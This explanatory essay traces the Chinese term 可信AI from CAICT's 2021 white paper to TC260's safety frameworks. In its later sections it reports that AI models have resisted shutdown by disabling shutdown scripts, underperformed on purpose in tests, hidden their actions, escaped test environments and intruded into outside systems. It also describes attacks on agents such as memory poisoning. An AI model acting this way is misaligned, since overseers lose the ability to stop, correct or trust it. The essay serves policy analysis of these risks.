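# 可信AI (trustworthy AI) in Chinese governance: from CAICT's 2021 white paper to TC260's safety frameworks

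## What 可信AI means, how it differs from 安全, and which bodies use it

可信AI (*kexin AI*, short for 可信人工智能) is the Chinese term for trustworthy AI. Its meaning comes mostly from two documents. The first is the 2021 *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* from CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, which describes trustworthy systems mainly as stable, explainable and fair. The second is the appendix of principles that the standards committee TC260 added to its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, which lists human control first.

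The two bodies could use one word for both ideas because its meaning is so broad. 可 (*ke*) works like the English ending "-able", and 信 (*xin*) means trust or belief, so 可信 can describe anything people can trust, such as a witness, a news report or a computer. The context determines who trusts the thing and what they trust it to do. Chinese policy documents on AI usually list 可信 alongside a few related terms.

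| Chinese | Literal gloss | Usual English | What it describes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 可信 (*kexin*) | trust-able | trustworthy, trusted, credible | people have grounds to trust the system |
| 可靠 (*kekao*) | lean-on-able | reliable | the system keeps working as expected |
| 可控 (*kekong*) | control-able | controllable | people can direct, limit or stop the system |
| 可解释 (*ke jieshi*) | explain-able | explainable | people can find out why the system gave a result |
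| 负责任 (*fu zeren*) | carrying responsibility | responsible | developers and users answer for the system |

The last of these differs from the rest because it concerns people's conduct rather than a property of the machine. English readers are more likely to confuse 可靠 with 可信. A loan-scoring program that always gives the same application the same score is 可靠, but if its scores are consistently unfair, few people would call it 可信.

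The English translation of 可信 also varies. *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (Wang, 2023), a CAICT slide deck, uses "trustworthy". *Trusted AI Governance Framework and Practice* (IGF, 2025), a session with Chinese speakers at the UN-convened Internet Governance Forum, uses "trusted" in its title and "trustworthy" in its description. Security engineers in the West make a distinction that 可信 does not mark: they call a component trusted if a system's security depends on it, whether or not it is trustworthy.

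可信 also has an older technical use in 可信计算 (*kexin jisuan*), trusted computing, which is a method for detecting tampering. The machine takes a digital fingerprint of each program before running it, and a protected chip stores the result. If the fingerprint differs from the expected one, something has altered the program.

Some of this outlook carries over to AI. Partly to help AI systems withstand attack, CAICT recommended federated learning, which trains a shared model without pooling everyone's data, and differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that nobody can pick out an individual. Both uses of 可信 also assume that an engineer can check for trust. But the overlap is limited because trusted computing does not address explainability or fairness, and a neural network can pass every fingerprint check and still invent facts or discriminate. In the white paper's preface, CAICT instead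 traced trustworthy AI to the principles that the G20 governments adopted in June 2019 and to European and American policy.

### 安全: safety and security in one word

English speakers tend to use "safety" for harm from accidents or from the system itself, and "security" for harm from attackers or harm to the state. 安全 (*anquan*) covers both. Chinese writers can narrow it by adding a noun, as in 网络安全 (cybersecurity) or 数据安全 (data security), but 人工智能安全 can mean AI safety, AI security or both, so a translator has to choose which English word to use.

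TC260 translates 安全 as "safety" in the title of its framework. The current version, *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026), is bilingual, with the English title "AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0". SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reprinted the English text of the first version as *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which also uses "Safety". The lawyer Liza Mark instead used "Security" for the first version in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024), which compares it with American risk guidance.

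English accounts of the second version also differ in their wording. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives the official aim as a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" environment for AI development. CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* uses "secure" as the first adjective. The CADE notice opens with the stray words "ChatGPT said:", so it is weak evidence of anything except how the wording spreads. Still, someone reading only the English could easily take these for two policies, one about accidents and one about hackers.

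In Framework 3.0, TC260 uses 安全 more broadly than either "safety" or "security" alone. The risks it lists include hallucinated answers, biased algorithms, poisoned training data, foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips, and AI that escapes human control.

CAICT's 2018 white paper on 人工智能安全 used 安全 in a broad sense. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) rendered the title as "AI Security White Paper". The paper divided the subject into risks, applications and management. The risks ranged from backdoors in machine-learning software and skewed training data to structural unemployment and threats to the political system. The applications were uses of AI *for* 安全, including intrusion detection, financial risk control, censorship and the monitoring of public opinion. Neither English word fits this whole range well, since "safety" is an odd heading for censorship and "security" an unnatural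 one for job losses. The translation uses "public security" in one paragraph and "public safety" in the next for what appears to be the same idea.

The political sense is still in use. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety*, a draft Chinese standard translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the translators warn that "safety and security" covers everything from people's physical safety to the censorship of content critical of Communist Party rule. Using both English words is probably the most honest solution, and Chinese industry has done so at least once. The company commitments in IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), an effort led by CAICT, have 安全 in their Chinese title and "Security and Safety" in their English one.

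安全 means protection from harm, while 可信 means there are grounds to rely on something. A chatbot that refused every question would be 安全 in most senses, but nobody would have a reason to rely on it. Chinese institutions do not separate the terms strictly. TC260 put its trustworthy AI principles inside a framework on 安全. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on governing AI 安全, lists CAICT's 2021 white paper among its foundations. In the 2026 report, CAICT argued that AI needs its own approach because its risks arise in more varied places than those of networks or data and are harder to test for. 中国电子信息行业联合会, an industry federation, joined the two words as 安全可信 in the title of its standard *人工智能融合应用安全可信管理指南* (2024), whose official English title uses "security and trustworthy management". Usually, 安全 refers to the field of policy and 可信 to one quality that policymakers want within it.

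### The bodies and the force of their documents

CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). MacroPolo (2021), an American research outlet on China's economy, described it as an influential think tank that often represents the ministry's position. The OECD's policy database lists the ministry itself as the organisation responsible for the *White Paper on Trustworthy AI*. CAICT wrote the paper with the JD Explore Academy, a research lab of the e-commerce company JD.

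TC260, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, belongs to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC). On AI, it works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 has close ties to the CAC, whose data and technology centre was among the organisations it brought together to draft Framework 3.0, according to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Reporters sometimes credit the CAC with the committee's work. CADE reported that the CAC unveiled Framework 2.0, while SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* names TC260.

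Other bodies also use the term. The information technology standards committee TC28 has had a working group on trustworthiness in its AI subcommittee since August 2020. A researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the group, with deputies from companies such as SenseTime. SESEC lists a white paper on trustworthy AI standardisation among the group's projects. The Ministry of Science and Technology's expert committee on AI governance wrote the 2019 principles and the 2021 ethics norms.

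These bodies publish documents of very different weight. The OECD database marks CAICT's white paper as non-binding. The TC260 frameworks are also guidance, but a regulator backs them. In a television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they judge a company. This is one expert's view, not law, but it suggests why a company might follow a text that carries no penalties.

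TC260 also issues practice guides and guidelines. In TC260's draft *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), its secretariat defines the practice guides as technical documents related to standards, which means they are not standards themselves. The committee's ethics and safety guidelines of May 2026 have a similar status and are officially described as a "principle-based and reference technical document" (World Internet Conference, 2026).

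Under China's Standardization Law, companies must comply with mandatory national standards, while the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones (推荐性). A recommended standard can still bind a company if a contract or regulation refers to it. Much of TC260's output consists of recommended standards. A law firm's monthly digest, 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), records three new projects for recommended standards in June 2026 alone. One recommended standard, in force since November 2025, sets requirements for generative AI services. In CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the translators doubt that anyone can enforce the standard's stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

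Mandatory standards for AI are rarer. In July 2026 the SAC approved the drafting of one on the 安全 of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报 第30期* (2026), a weekly industry bulletin, called it the first of its kind in the world. The standard will not be binding until the government issues it.

Regulations, in the broad sense that includes the "measures" (办法) of ministries and regulators, are law, and authorities can punish companies that break them. A recent example is the interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction, which took effect in July 2026 (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, *网信产业动态周报 第28期*, 2026). A general AI Law would rank higher, but at the end of that month a spokesman for China's planning commission was still promising to speed up its drafting. The white paper, the TC260 appendix, the federation's standard and the ethics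 norms, all of which have 可信 in a title or heading, are voluntary.

### How the term entered Chinese policy

Chinese accounts commonly credit the computer scientist He Jifeng with introducing the phrase 可信人工智能 in 2017. The attribution is plausible because he had long worked on 可信软件 (trustworthy software), programs whose makers can show, by proof or testing, that the software behaves as specified. The government took up the phrase later.

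The national AI development plan of the same year uses the formula 安全、可靠、可控 (safe or secure, reliable, controllable). Xi Jinping used the same three words at a Politburo study session in October 2018, in a passage that CAICT quoted at the start of its white paper. The formula does not include 可信, but a journal article, *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, summarises the plan as calling for AI that is "trustable and reliable", which sounds like an early official use of the term. CAICT's own 2018 paper on 安全 mentions trustworthy AI as a topic of international standards work that China ought to join.

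The science ministry's expert committee, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, published China's first national principles for AI governance, *新一代人工智能治理原则*, in June 2019. Their theme was 负责任 (responsible) AI, and none of the eight principles has 可信 in its heading. Under the fifth, 安全可控 ("safe and controllable"), the committee asked developers to keep improving transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and gradually achieve systems that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust. For "trust" it used 可信赖 (*kexinlai*), a longer form of 可信 that also suggests "dependable". Trustworthiness was thus the last in a list of engineering goals, while responsibility had its own principle, addressed to developers and users.

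Two years later, the same committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) used 可信 in the heading of a requirement. Its ethics norms of September 2021, published in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布*, set six basic requirements: to advance human welfare, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, ensure controllability and trustworthiness (确保可控可信), strengthen responsibility, and raise ethical literacy. The committee presented the norms as ethical guidance and attached no penalties.

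The explanation under the fourth heading doesn't mention accuracy, fairness or explainability, which would surprise a reader of CAICT's white paper, published two months earlier. It requires that people keep full power to make their own decisions and that AI always stay under human control. It also gives people the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, and to leave an interaction with AI or halt an AI system's operation at any time. The engineering qualities are in a later article on research and development, where 可信赖 again comes last in a list, after "verifiable", "traceable" and "predictable". The norms therefore contain both ideas of trustworthiness, but only the one about control is a basic requirement.

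The two meanings may partly reflect the aims of the agencies behind them, an industry ministry that wants dependable products and an internet regulator that wants control. The ethics norms don't fit that explanation well, because they also tie 可信 to control but came from a committee of the science ministry, four years before TC260 wrote its appendix. The fifth governance principle of TC260's Framework 3.0, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, ends with exactly the same clause as the committee's explanation of 可控可信: 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

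## How CAICT defines trustworthy AI and tests for it

CAICT and the JD Explore Academy wrote their July 2021 white paper because people had begun to distrust AI, and because the principles that governments and companies had issued to reassure them were too abstract for engineers to apply. In the preface, CAICT called it an urgent task for industry to turn those principles into technologies and products.

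To explain the distrust, CAICT's Wang cited a report in his 2023 slides for UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, that the company RealAI had unlocked 19 phones with a pair of glasses designed to fool face recognition. He also cited deepfakes, chatbots that reveal personal information, and "black box" algorithms that prevent users from finding out how a system reached a decision about them.

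### The five groups of qualities

CAICT defined trustworthy AI by listing five groups of qualities. The table follows the version of the framework in Wang's slides, which adds steps for developers and tests for outside assessors.

| Group | What developers should do | What assessors test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable and controllable | let a person take over, protect the model from attack, monitor it in use | security, robustness |
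| Transparent and explainable | disclose the use of AI, explain the system's purpose, functions and algorithm | reproducibility |
| Privacy protection | assess data risks, apply differential privacy, monitor data security | compliance in collecting, using and storing data |
| Clear responsibilities | keep logs and training records, set out users' rights and duties, arrange compensation | traceability |
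| Diversity and tolerance | use a broad sample of data, design for fairness, open feedback channels | fairness |

Human control is on the list, but only as one design feature among many, whereas TC260 later put it first.

CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022) describes the techniques in more detail. The main concern for reliability is deliberate attack. An attacker can add bad examples to the training data, plant a hidden trigger in the model, or alter its input. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make a self-driving car read it as a speed limit sign. Huawei and Baidu have built tools that test how stable a model is.

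Explainability is harder. If a model rejects a loan application, an engineer can look for the features of the application that counted most, trace which training examples shaped the model, or visualize its intermediate steps. The engineer can also fit a simple model that imitates the complex one for similar applications, but this can mislead because the imitation may give the same answers for different reasons. In 2022 CAICT judged this research to be at an early stage. By January 2026 it thought the black-box problem was getting worse, because nobody can measure how each of a model's hundreds of billions of parameters affects a given answer.

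For fairness, CAICT recommended varied data, regular checks on that data, and algorithms that include a numerical measure of fairness. A bank using such an algorithm for lending would still have to choose the measure, because if two groups of borrowers repay at different rates, no useful model can equalize both approval rates and error rates between them.

Clear responsibilities differ from the other groups because they depend more on records and contracts than on algorithms. Wang's slides borrow "four rulers" for judging trustworthiness from the computer scientist Tao Dacheng: stability, interpretability, privacy protection and fairness. Understandably, none of the four covers responsibility, since testing a model can't settle who should pay when it fails.

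CAICT acknowledged in 2022 that stability, fairness and explainability sometimes support and sometimes limit one another, and that most research had studied them one at a time. This complicates testing against a checklist, because a developer could improve a system's score on one item while lowering it on another.

### Federated learning and differential privacy

Federated learning and differential privacy are the white paper's two main techniques for protecting personal data. To see how the first works, suppose two hospitals want a shared model for detecting a disease but may not exchange patient records:

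1. A coordinator sends both hospitals the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records, which changes the model's internal numbers.
3. Each hospital sends back the changed numbers and keeps the records.
4. The coordinator averages the numbers, giving more weight to the hospital with more records, and starts again with the new model.

If a hospital with 1,000 records returns 0.2 for one of these numbers, and a hospital with 3,000 records returns 0.6, the new value is (1,000 × 0.2 + 3,000 × 0.6) / 4,000 = 0.5.

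Chinese industry describes such methods with the slogan "data usable but not visible". CAICT repeated it in 2026 when describing how energy companies use federated learning on their internal research platforms. The slogan slightly overstates what these methods achieve. The numbers that a hospital sends back depend on its patients, and a skilled attacker can sometimes reconstruct patient records from those numbers. A dishonest participant can also send harmful numbers, and the coordinator cannot check them against the hidden data. If the hospitals treat very different patients, the average may suit neither.

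Differential privacy addresses the first of these weaknesses. The random noise it adds limits how much one person's data can change the result:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one person's record, M is the randomised method that produces the result, and S is any set of possible results. The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is. When ε is close to zero, the results look almost the same whatever that person's record contains.

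For example, in a survey about an embarrassing illness, each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone with the illness therefore says yes with probability 0.75, and someone without it with probability 0.25. The ratio of these probabilities is e^ε = 3, so ε is about 1.1.

If 100 of 1,000 people have the illness, on average 75 of them and 225 of the healthy people will say yes. Three out of four yes answers then come from healthy people, so a "yes" proves little about anyone. The researchers can still recover the total because they know the odds of the coin: (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.10, or 100 people in 1,000. When engineers train a model, they usually add the noise to the training steps instead of to people's answers, but the same inequality applies.

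More noise improves privacy but reduces accuracy, and the loss of accuracy tends to hurt small groups most, which brings privacy into conflict with fairness. The protection also weakens with repeated use. If the researchers ask the same question twice, with fresh coin flips, the limit rises from 3 to 9. How large an ε is acceptable is a judgment someone has to make, since it can't be settled mathematically. Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about groups. An insurer could learn from the survey that the illness is common in one town and raise everyone's premiums there.

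### Advice on law, insurance and general AI

The white paper recommended drafting more legislation on trustworthy AI, developing commercial AI insurance, and being cautious about research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most kinds of mental work as well as people.

The insurance idea fits the group on clear responsibilities. If a delivery robot injures a pedestrian, it could take years to establish whether the developer, the data supplier or the operator was at fault, but an insurer could pay the victim in the meantime. Insurers would also have a reason to demand test results before setting a premium.

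CAICT's caution about AGI has not become a priority in its later work. Issue 24 of AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, covered a November 2025 report in which CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT gave AGI-related loss of control a "medium-low" priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, though it recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. After a year of fast progress since then, the judgement about likelihood looks less secure.

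### From a list to a method

CAICT's 2022 white paper widened the term "trustworthy AI" from a description of a technology or product to include a "methodology" for carrying out governance requirements. This methodology covers a company's management, research and operations, as well as joint work across the industry. The paper's overall framework presents trustworthy AI as the bridge between governance and industrial practice.

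The change made the idea more useful to companies by giving them a starting point, but it also made the term easier to claim. A company can practise trustworthy AI in this sense by appointing a committee and writing down procedures, before anyone has shown that its product is fair or explainable.

Wang spoke frankly about this danger at UNCTAD in March 2023. One of his slides is headed "'Empty talk' of Trustworthy AI is not enough", and he noted that some scholars accuse companies of using ethical principles as "moral whitewashing". He also complained that programmers find ethical problems hard to solve, and that some face-recognition apps photograph a user's whole body without telling them. He proposed giving companies a dedicated team, a list of design requirements, tests during development and continuous monitoring afterwards.

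He then applied the method to two kinds of product. For recommendation systems that keep showing people more of the same, he suggested letting users report what they dislike and mixing in items from other categories. For deepfakes, he proposed a visible label for viewers and a hidden watermark that helps regulators trace the source.

CAICT published another white paper in July 2023, with Tsinghua University and the financial technology company Ant Group. According to Ant's summary, AntTech's *2023 Trusted AI White Paper*, it extended the subject to large models and AI-generated content, and included a chapter on assessment tools and case studies. The summary also says that in April 2023 the Communist Party's Central Committee had stressed the importance of developing general AI while managing the risks. National policy was therefore encouraging research on which CAICT had advised caution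 two years earlier.

### The 可信AI evaluations

The testing programme began before the white paper. In 2020 the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), whose secretariat is CAICT, published a first batch of trustworthiness results covering 16 commercial systems from 11 companies. The 2021 list then gave this testing a fuller theory.

Companies take part voluntarily. CAICT recruits them with open calls, and its staff then compare each product with a published standard. In one 2026 call, for example, CAICT invited makers of AI marketing and customer-service platforms to fill in a form by 30 June, though that assessment does not carry the 可信AI name.

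The standards cover much more than trust. SenseTime's *A First in China* reports that the company's SenseNova model received the top grade, 4+, in CAICT's first 可信AI evaluation of multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. More than 60 organisations developed the standard, which has over 30 indicators in four modules: core capabilities, comprehension, generation and specialised testing. SenseTime praised its model for combining different kinds of input, working in many industries and being easy to use. These strengths are hard to match to any of the five groups in the 2021 white paper.

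Evaluations from 2026 do assess trust as a separate area. In June, Huawei Cloud passed one on the quality of its token services, which provide access to AI models billed by the amount of text processed. 证券时报's *华为云通过中国信通院“可信AI-Token服务质量评估”* (2026) lists six areas, including trustworthiness and billing. In August, an iFlytek agent for procurement and tendering became the first product to pass a third evaluation, also at grade 4+, according to 第一财经's *讯飞招采助手通过中国信通院AI招采能力评估* (2026). That evaluation's three areas were technical ability, practical application, and trustworthiness and compliance.

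None of these three announcements gives the number of applicants, the number that passed or the names of any that failed, so readers cannot tell whether a 4+ is rare or typical. News of the grades also comes largely from the companies that earned them, and a company with a poor grade has no reason to publicize it.

These gaps support a wider objection that a voluntary label from a body close to industry proves little. Companies choose whether to apply and which product to submit. Industry organisations help write the standards, and CAICT runs the secretariat of an industry alliance. A high overall grade may also reflect a product's abilities more than its fairness or its treatment of personal data.

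In 2022, CAICT replied that the results help customers choose between products. That answer is reasonable for a company buying procurement software, which mostly wants to know whether the software works, but weaker for a job applicant or borrower who is assessed by a system that someone else chose.

CAICT's other tests are better evidence that it is willing to publish bad results. Along with its November 2025 report, it released the results of security tests on 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, according to AI Safety in China. Anyone can download such models, so CAICT can test them without a company applying. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. When testers posed as non-experts and asked for attack code, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do harm without changes. The models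 refused fewer than 40% of the more advanced attacks on their safeguards, and resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes only 53.7% of the time.

In its January 2026 report, CAICT also gave discouraging figures for hallucination, the invention of false or unsupported content. Its AI institute had measured rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for multimodal models, though the report didn't break these down by company. CAICT also admitted that the industry has no agreed system of safety tests and that results from different testing bodies are hard to compare.

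CAICT's evaluations have enough commercial value for others to misuse its name. In November 2026, its AI institute warned that some organisations were falsely using the name to offer assessments of AI data quality (澎湃新闻, *中国信通院人工智能研究所：个别机构假借名义开展AI数据质量评估技术服务*, 2026).

### From 可信 to 安全 in CAICT's later work

CAICT's recent work for industry has used the word 安全 more than 可信. In December 2024 the AIIA published voluntary safety commitments that CAICT had drafted. By the January 2026 report, 22 companies had signed. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of what they were doing to meet the commitments, including how they organised their safety teams and tested their models.

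CAICT launched an expanded version that same month at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others. The full text, which IT之家 published in Chinese and English, has seven commitments:

- Appoint a safety lead and manage risks throughout a system's life.
- Test models before releasing or updating them, including by red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker.
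- Protect training data and customers' data.
- Secure the hardware and software that run the system.
- Tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
- Research frontier safety and guard against misuse in high-risk fields.
- Cooperate internationally and spread the benefits of AI.

The last commitment and the part about frontier risks were new. Most of the rest would fit under the white paper's headings on reliability, transparency and privacy. But none of the seven commitments requires a company to test for fairness or to explain individual decisions, which were two of CAICT's three core concerns in 2021.

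The commitments also let companies set their own risk baselines. CAICT said it would follow up with disclosures and testing, but in January 2026 it was still recommending tests as a future way to verify companies' disclosures.

That report, on 安全治理 (safety governance), has its own framework, which combines management and technical measures across a model's development, deployment and use. The framework still includes the older qualities, often applied to a particular industry. For example, banks adjust their models to reduce bias, and coal mines check an AI system's instructions against safety rules and have the system list the main reasons for them.

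The report also describes the AI Safety Benchmark, a set of more than a million test items that CAICT and over 30 organisations use to evaluate large models. The benchmark covers legal and political red lines, data security and social ethics. CAICT noted in its November 2025 report that Chinese safety tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intent. A model can do well on the Chinese tests by refusing forbidden topics, so a good score is little evidence that its other answers are reliable.

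The biggest change since 2021 is in how CAICT treats control. In the old framework, a developer could make a system controllable by designing a way for a person to take over. That safeguard is of limited use if the model can interfere with it, and CAICT's 2026 report cited an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model avoided being shut down in 7 of 100 trials. The report also cited research suggesting that some models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. To detect this kind of deception, it recommended disguised tests and monitoring of models' reasoning.

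## The trustworthy AI principles in TC260's safety frameworks

TC260 called for "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent" AI in its first AI Safety Governance Framework, released on 9 September 2024, but did not list trustworthiness among the framework's aims. The official English text that SESEC reprinted has four governance principles, none of which concerns human control: tolerate innovation but act on dangers, adjust quickly as risks change, combine technology with management, and cooperate internationally.

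TC260 already covered much of what CAICT had called trustworthiness, but as a set of risks. It warned about algorithms that nobody can explain, biased results, systems that fail under attack and leaks of personal data. The last risk, listed under ethics, was that AI might escape human control. TC260 said that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people.

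### What Framework 2.0 added

In version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, TC260 added a separate governance principle on control, 可信应用、防范失控 ("ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control"), and an appendix titled 可信人工智能基本准则 ("Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI").

The first item in the appendix calls for a human control system at "critical stages", so that people "retain the final decision-making authority", in the official English that Sheehan and Singer quote. To follow this, a developer would have to decide which stages are critical and build in a point where a person can approve, change or refuse the result. The operator would then need to assign someone with enough time and knowledge to refuse it.

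When hospital software reads a scan, a doctor can exercise final authority by signing the diagnosis. Nobody can approve each decision of a program that blocks thousands of suspicious network connections a second, so final authority there can only mean the power to set the program's limits and to stop it. The English wording allows both readings, and the second requires much less of an operator.

The appendix also calls for value alignment, according to Jiang's China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025). Alignment means getting a system to act on human values, and it matters most when no one is supervising the system. Developers pursue it mainly through training and testing. In Framework 3.0, TC260 describes several ways it can fail. A model may not learn its safety rules in training, or false and biased data may distort its values. The maker of a closed model sets those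 rules alone, and outsiders can hardly audit them. Users can remove the rules from an open model, and its maker cannot repair every copy.

The principle's other key term is 失控 (loss of control). Tsinghua University's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. The glossary distinguishes between a thing no longer working according to set rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to direct it. TC260 has used the term more widely. One risk in Framework 2.0 is "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The worry is that terrorists could gain this knowledge from an AI system, which could happen even if the system were obeying its user perfectly.

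Two Chinese experts read the additions as a major change. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the core objective had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He called this shift a "major leap" in governance logic. Jiang reports that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said the new principle must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. In another passage, translated by Sheehan and Singer, Hong credited version 2.0 with bringing existential risks "into policy considerations".

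Hong's claim is the safer of the two. Wang's is hard to reconcile with the text, since even in version 3.0 TC260 calls the innovative development of AI its first priority (第一要务). Sheehan and Singer also point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they doubt this will change. Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's site, so it is better evidence of how the CAC wants people to read the framework than of what the CAC will enforce.

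Wang's laboratory had already used "trustworthy" in a similar sense. Its position paper *Towards AI-45° Law: A Roadmap to Trustworthy AGI* (2024) argued that safety should advance in step with capability, which would give a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. The paper tied trustworthiness to a system's growing autonomy and to people's ability to intervene in what it does. This is much closer to TC260's appendix than to CAICT's list of product qualities, though the resemblance doesn't prove that TC260 took the idea from the laboratory.

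### Stop buttons and risk grades

To deal with loss of control, TC260 proposed mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker normally triggers automatically when a system crosses a limit, such as when a trading program loses too much money in a minute, while one-click control lets a person decide when to act.

TC260's draft practice guide of January 2026 has more detail. Under the guide, planners of an AI application should implement "human final control" (人类最终控制) through one-click takeover, rollback to an earlier version, and emergency shutdown. If a machine works near people, they must be able to turn it off easily by hand. After a serious incident, the operator should be able to shut the system down or switch to a backup. The backup matters because an abrupt halt can endanger people and property, as the guide warns in its rules on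 retiring a system.

The strength of the precautions depends on the risk. The first framework only proposed the idea of grading AI systems. Since version 2.0, TC260 has graded risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use. SESEC lists the five risk levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

TC260 grades uses of AI, while CAICT's evaluations mostly grade products. A language model that suggests recipes for a supermarket would probably get a low grade under TC260's approach, because a wrong answer would only spoil a dinner. If a power company let the same model switch equipment on and off, the grade would be higher because of the scenario alone.

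Under the draft guide, every organisation that builds or runs an application gets a rating for the maturity of its safety work, and the rating may not be lower than the application's risk level. A contractor rated 2 could work on the recipe assistant but would have to improve its rating before working on a hospital system at level 4. The operator must also repeat the safety tests every year, and again whenever the scenario, the system's intelligence or the scale of use changes markedly.

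This grading is a sensible way to avoid burdening harmless products, but its weak point is scale. A very capable model used by only ten researchers inside one company could be more dangerous than a chatbot with millions of users. The grading only works for such a model if one factor can outweigh the others. Sheehan and Singer found the 2.0 scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and TC260 left each sector's regulators to adapt it.

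### Agents and self-improvement in Framework 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. This version keeps the principle on trustworthy application and the appendix on trustworthy AI, and most of its new material concerns agents.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principle on trustworthy application | none | added | kept, and now names agents |
| Appendix on trustworthy AI | none | added | kept as Appendix 3 |
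| Risk grading | idea only | three factors, five levels | kept, with its own appendix |
| AI escaping human control | a future ethical risk | a future risk to society | also a fault in some current models |
| Agents | no separate category | defined as a term | own risk category and appendix |

In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 explains that AI has moved from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". It then lists four groups of risks for agents. A travel-booking agent, for example, may have more permissions than it needs, such as access to a whole bank account. It may misunderstand the request and book the wrong week. An attacker may tamper with a booking tool it relies on, or plant false information in its memory so that it prefers a fraudulent hotel from then on.

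Most of these are familiar security problems. An attacker who hijacks an agent takes control of it from its owner, and the agent need not have any aims of its own. A stronger off switch would limit the damage but not fix the cause, which is usually a carelessly granted permission or an unchecked tool.

TC260 also identifies a flaw in the models themselves. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions without authorisation, deceive its testers or refuse a user's instructions. The framework's box of reported cases includes models that altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep running after an order to stop. Others detected that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Still others broke out of a test environment to raise their scores and intruded into real outside systems.

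Like the shutdown experiment that CAICT cited, these cases undermine the remedies in the earlier framework. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour calls into question whether people can control and interrupt AI, and whether safety evaluations are valid. It also no longer treats the whole subject as speculation. In version 2.0, the committee wrote that a sudden leap in intelligence, after which AI might compete with people for control, could not be ruled out "in the future". The cases in version 3.0 are much less dramatic, but they have already happened.

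The wording of the principle has become more practical. In version 3.0, TC260 asks for work on "prominent risks", such as agents whose behaviour gets out of control, and for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Hong had connected threats to human survival with this principle, but they are now in the first principle, among the dangers that call for timely action. In 2024 that list covered only national security, the public interest and individual rights.

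TC260 says much less about self-improvement. According to the preface, AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, as models optimise themselves and improve recursively (自我递归提升). TC260 calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed human foresight and control. Agents have a nine-page appendix in the Chinese text, while self-improvement has no heading in the table of contents. The trustworthy AI principles come directly after that appendix and take up two pages.

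The difference is understandable, because a company can check an agent's permissions today, while it is less clear what a standard on self-improvement would require. Still, human control over a finished product is of limited help if the problem arises earlier, while one model is helping to build the next.

### Which term contains the other?

CAICT and TC260 seem to nest trustworthiness and 安全 in opposite ways. CAICT's 2021 list includes 安全 among the things assessors test, so it is part of being trustworthy. TC260 made trustworthiness one of five principles, and the subject of one appendix, in a document about 安全.

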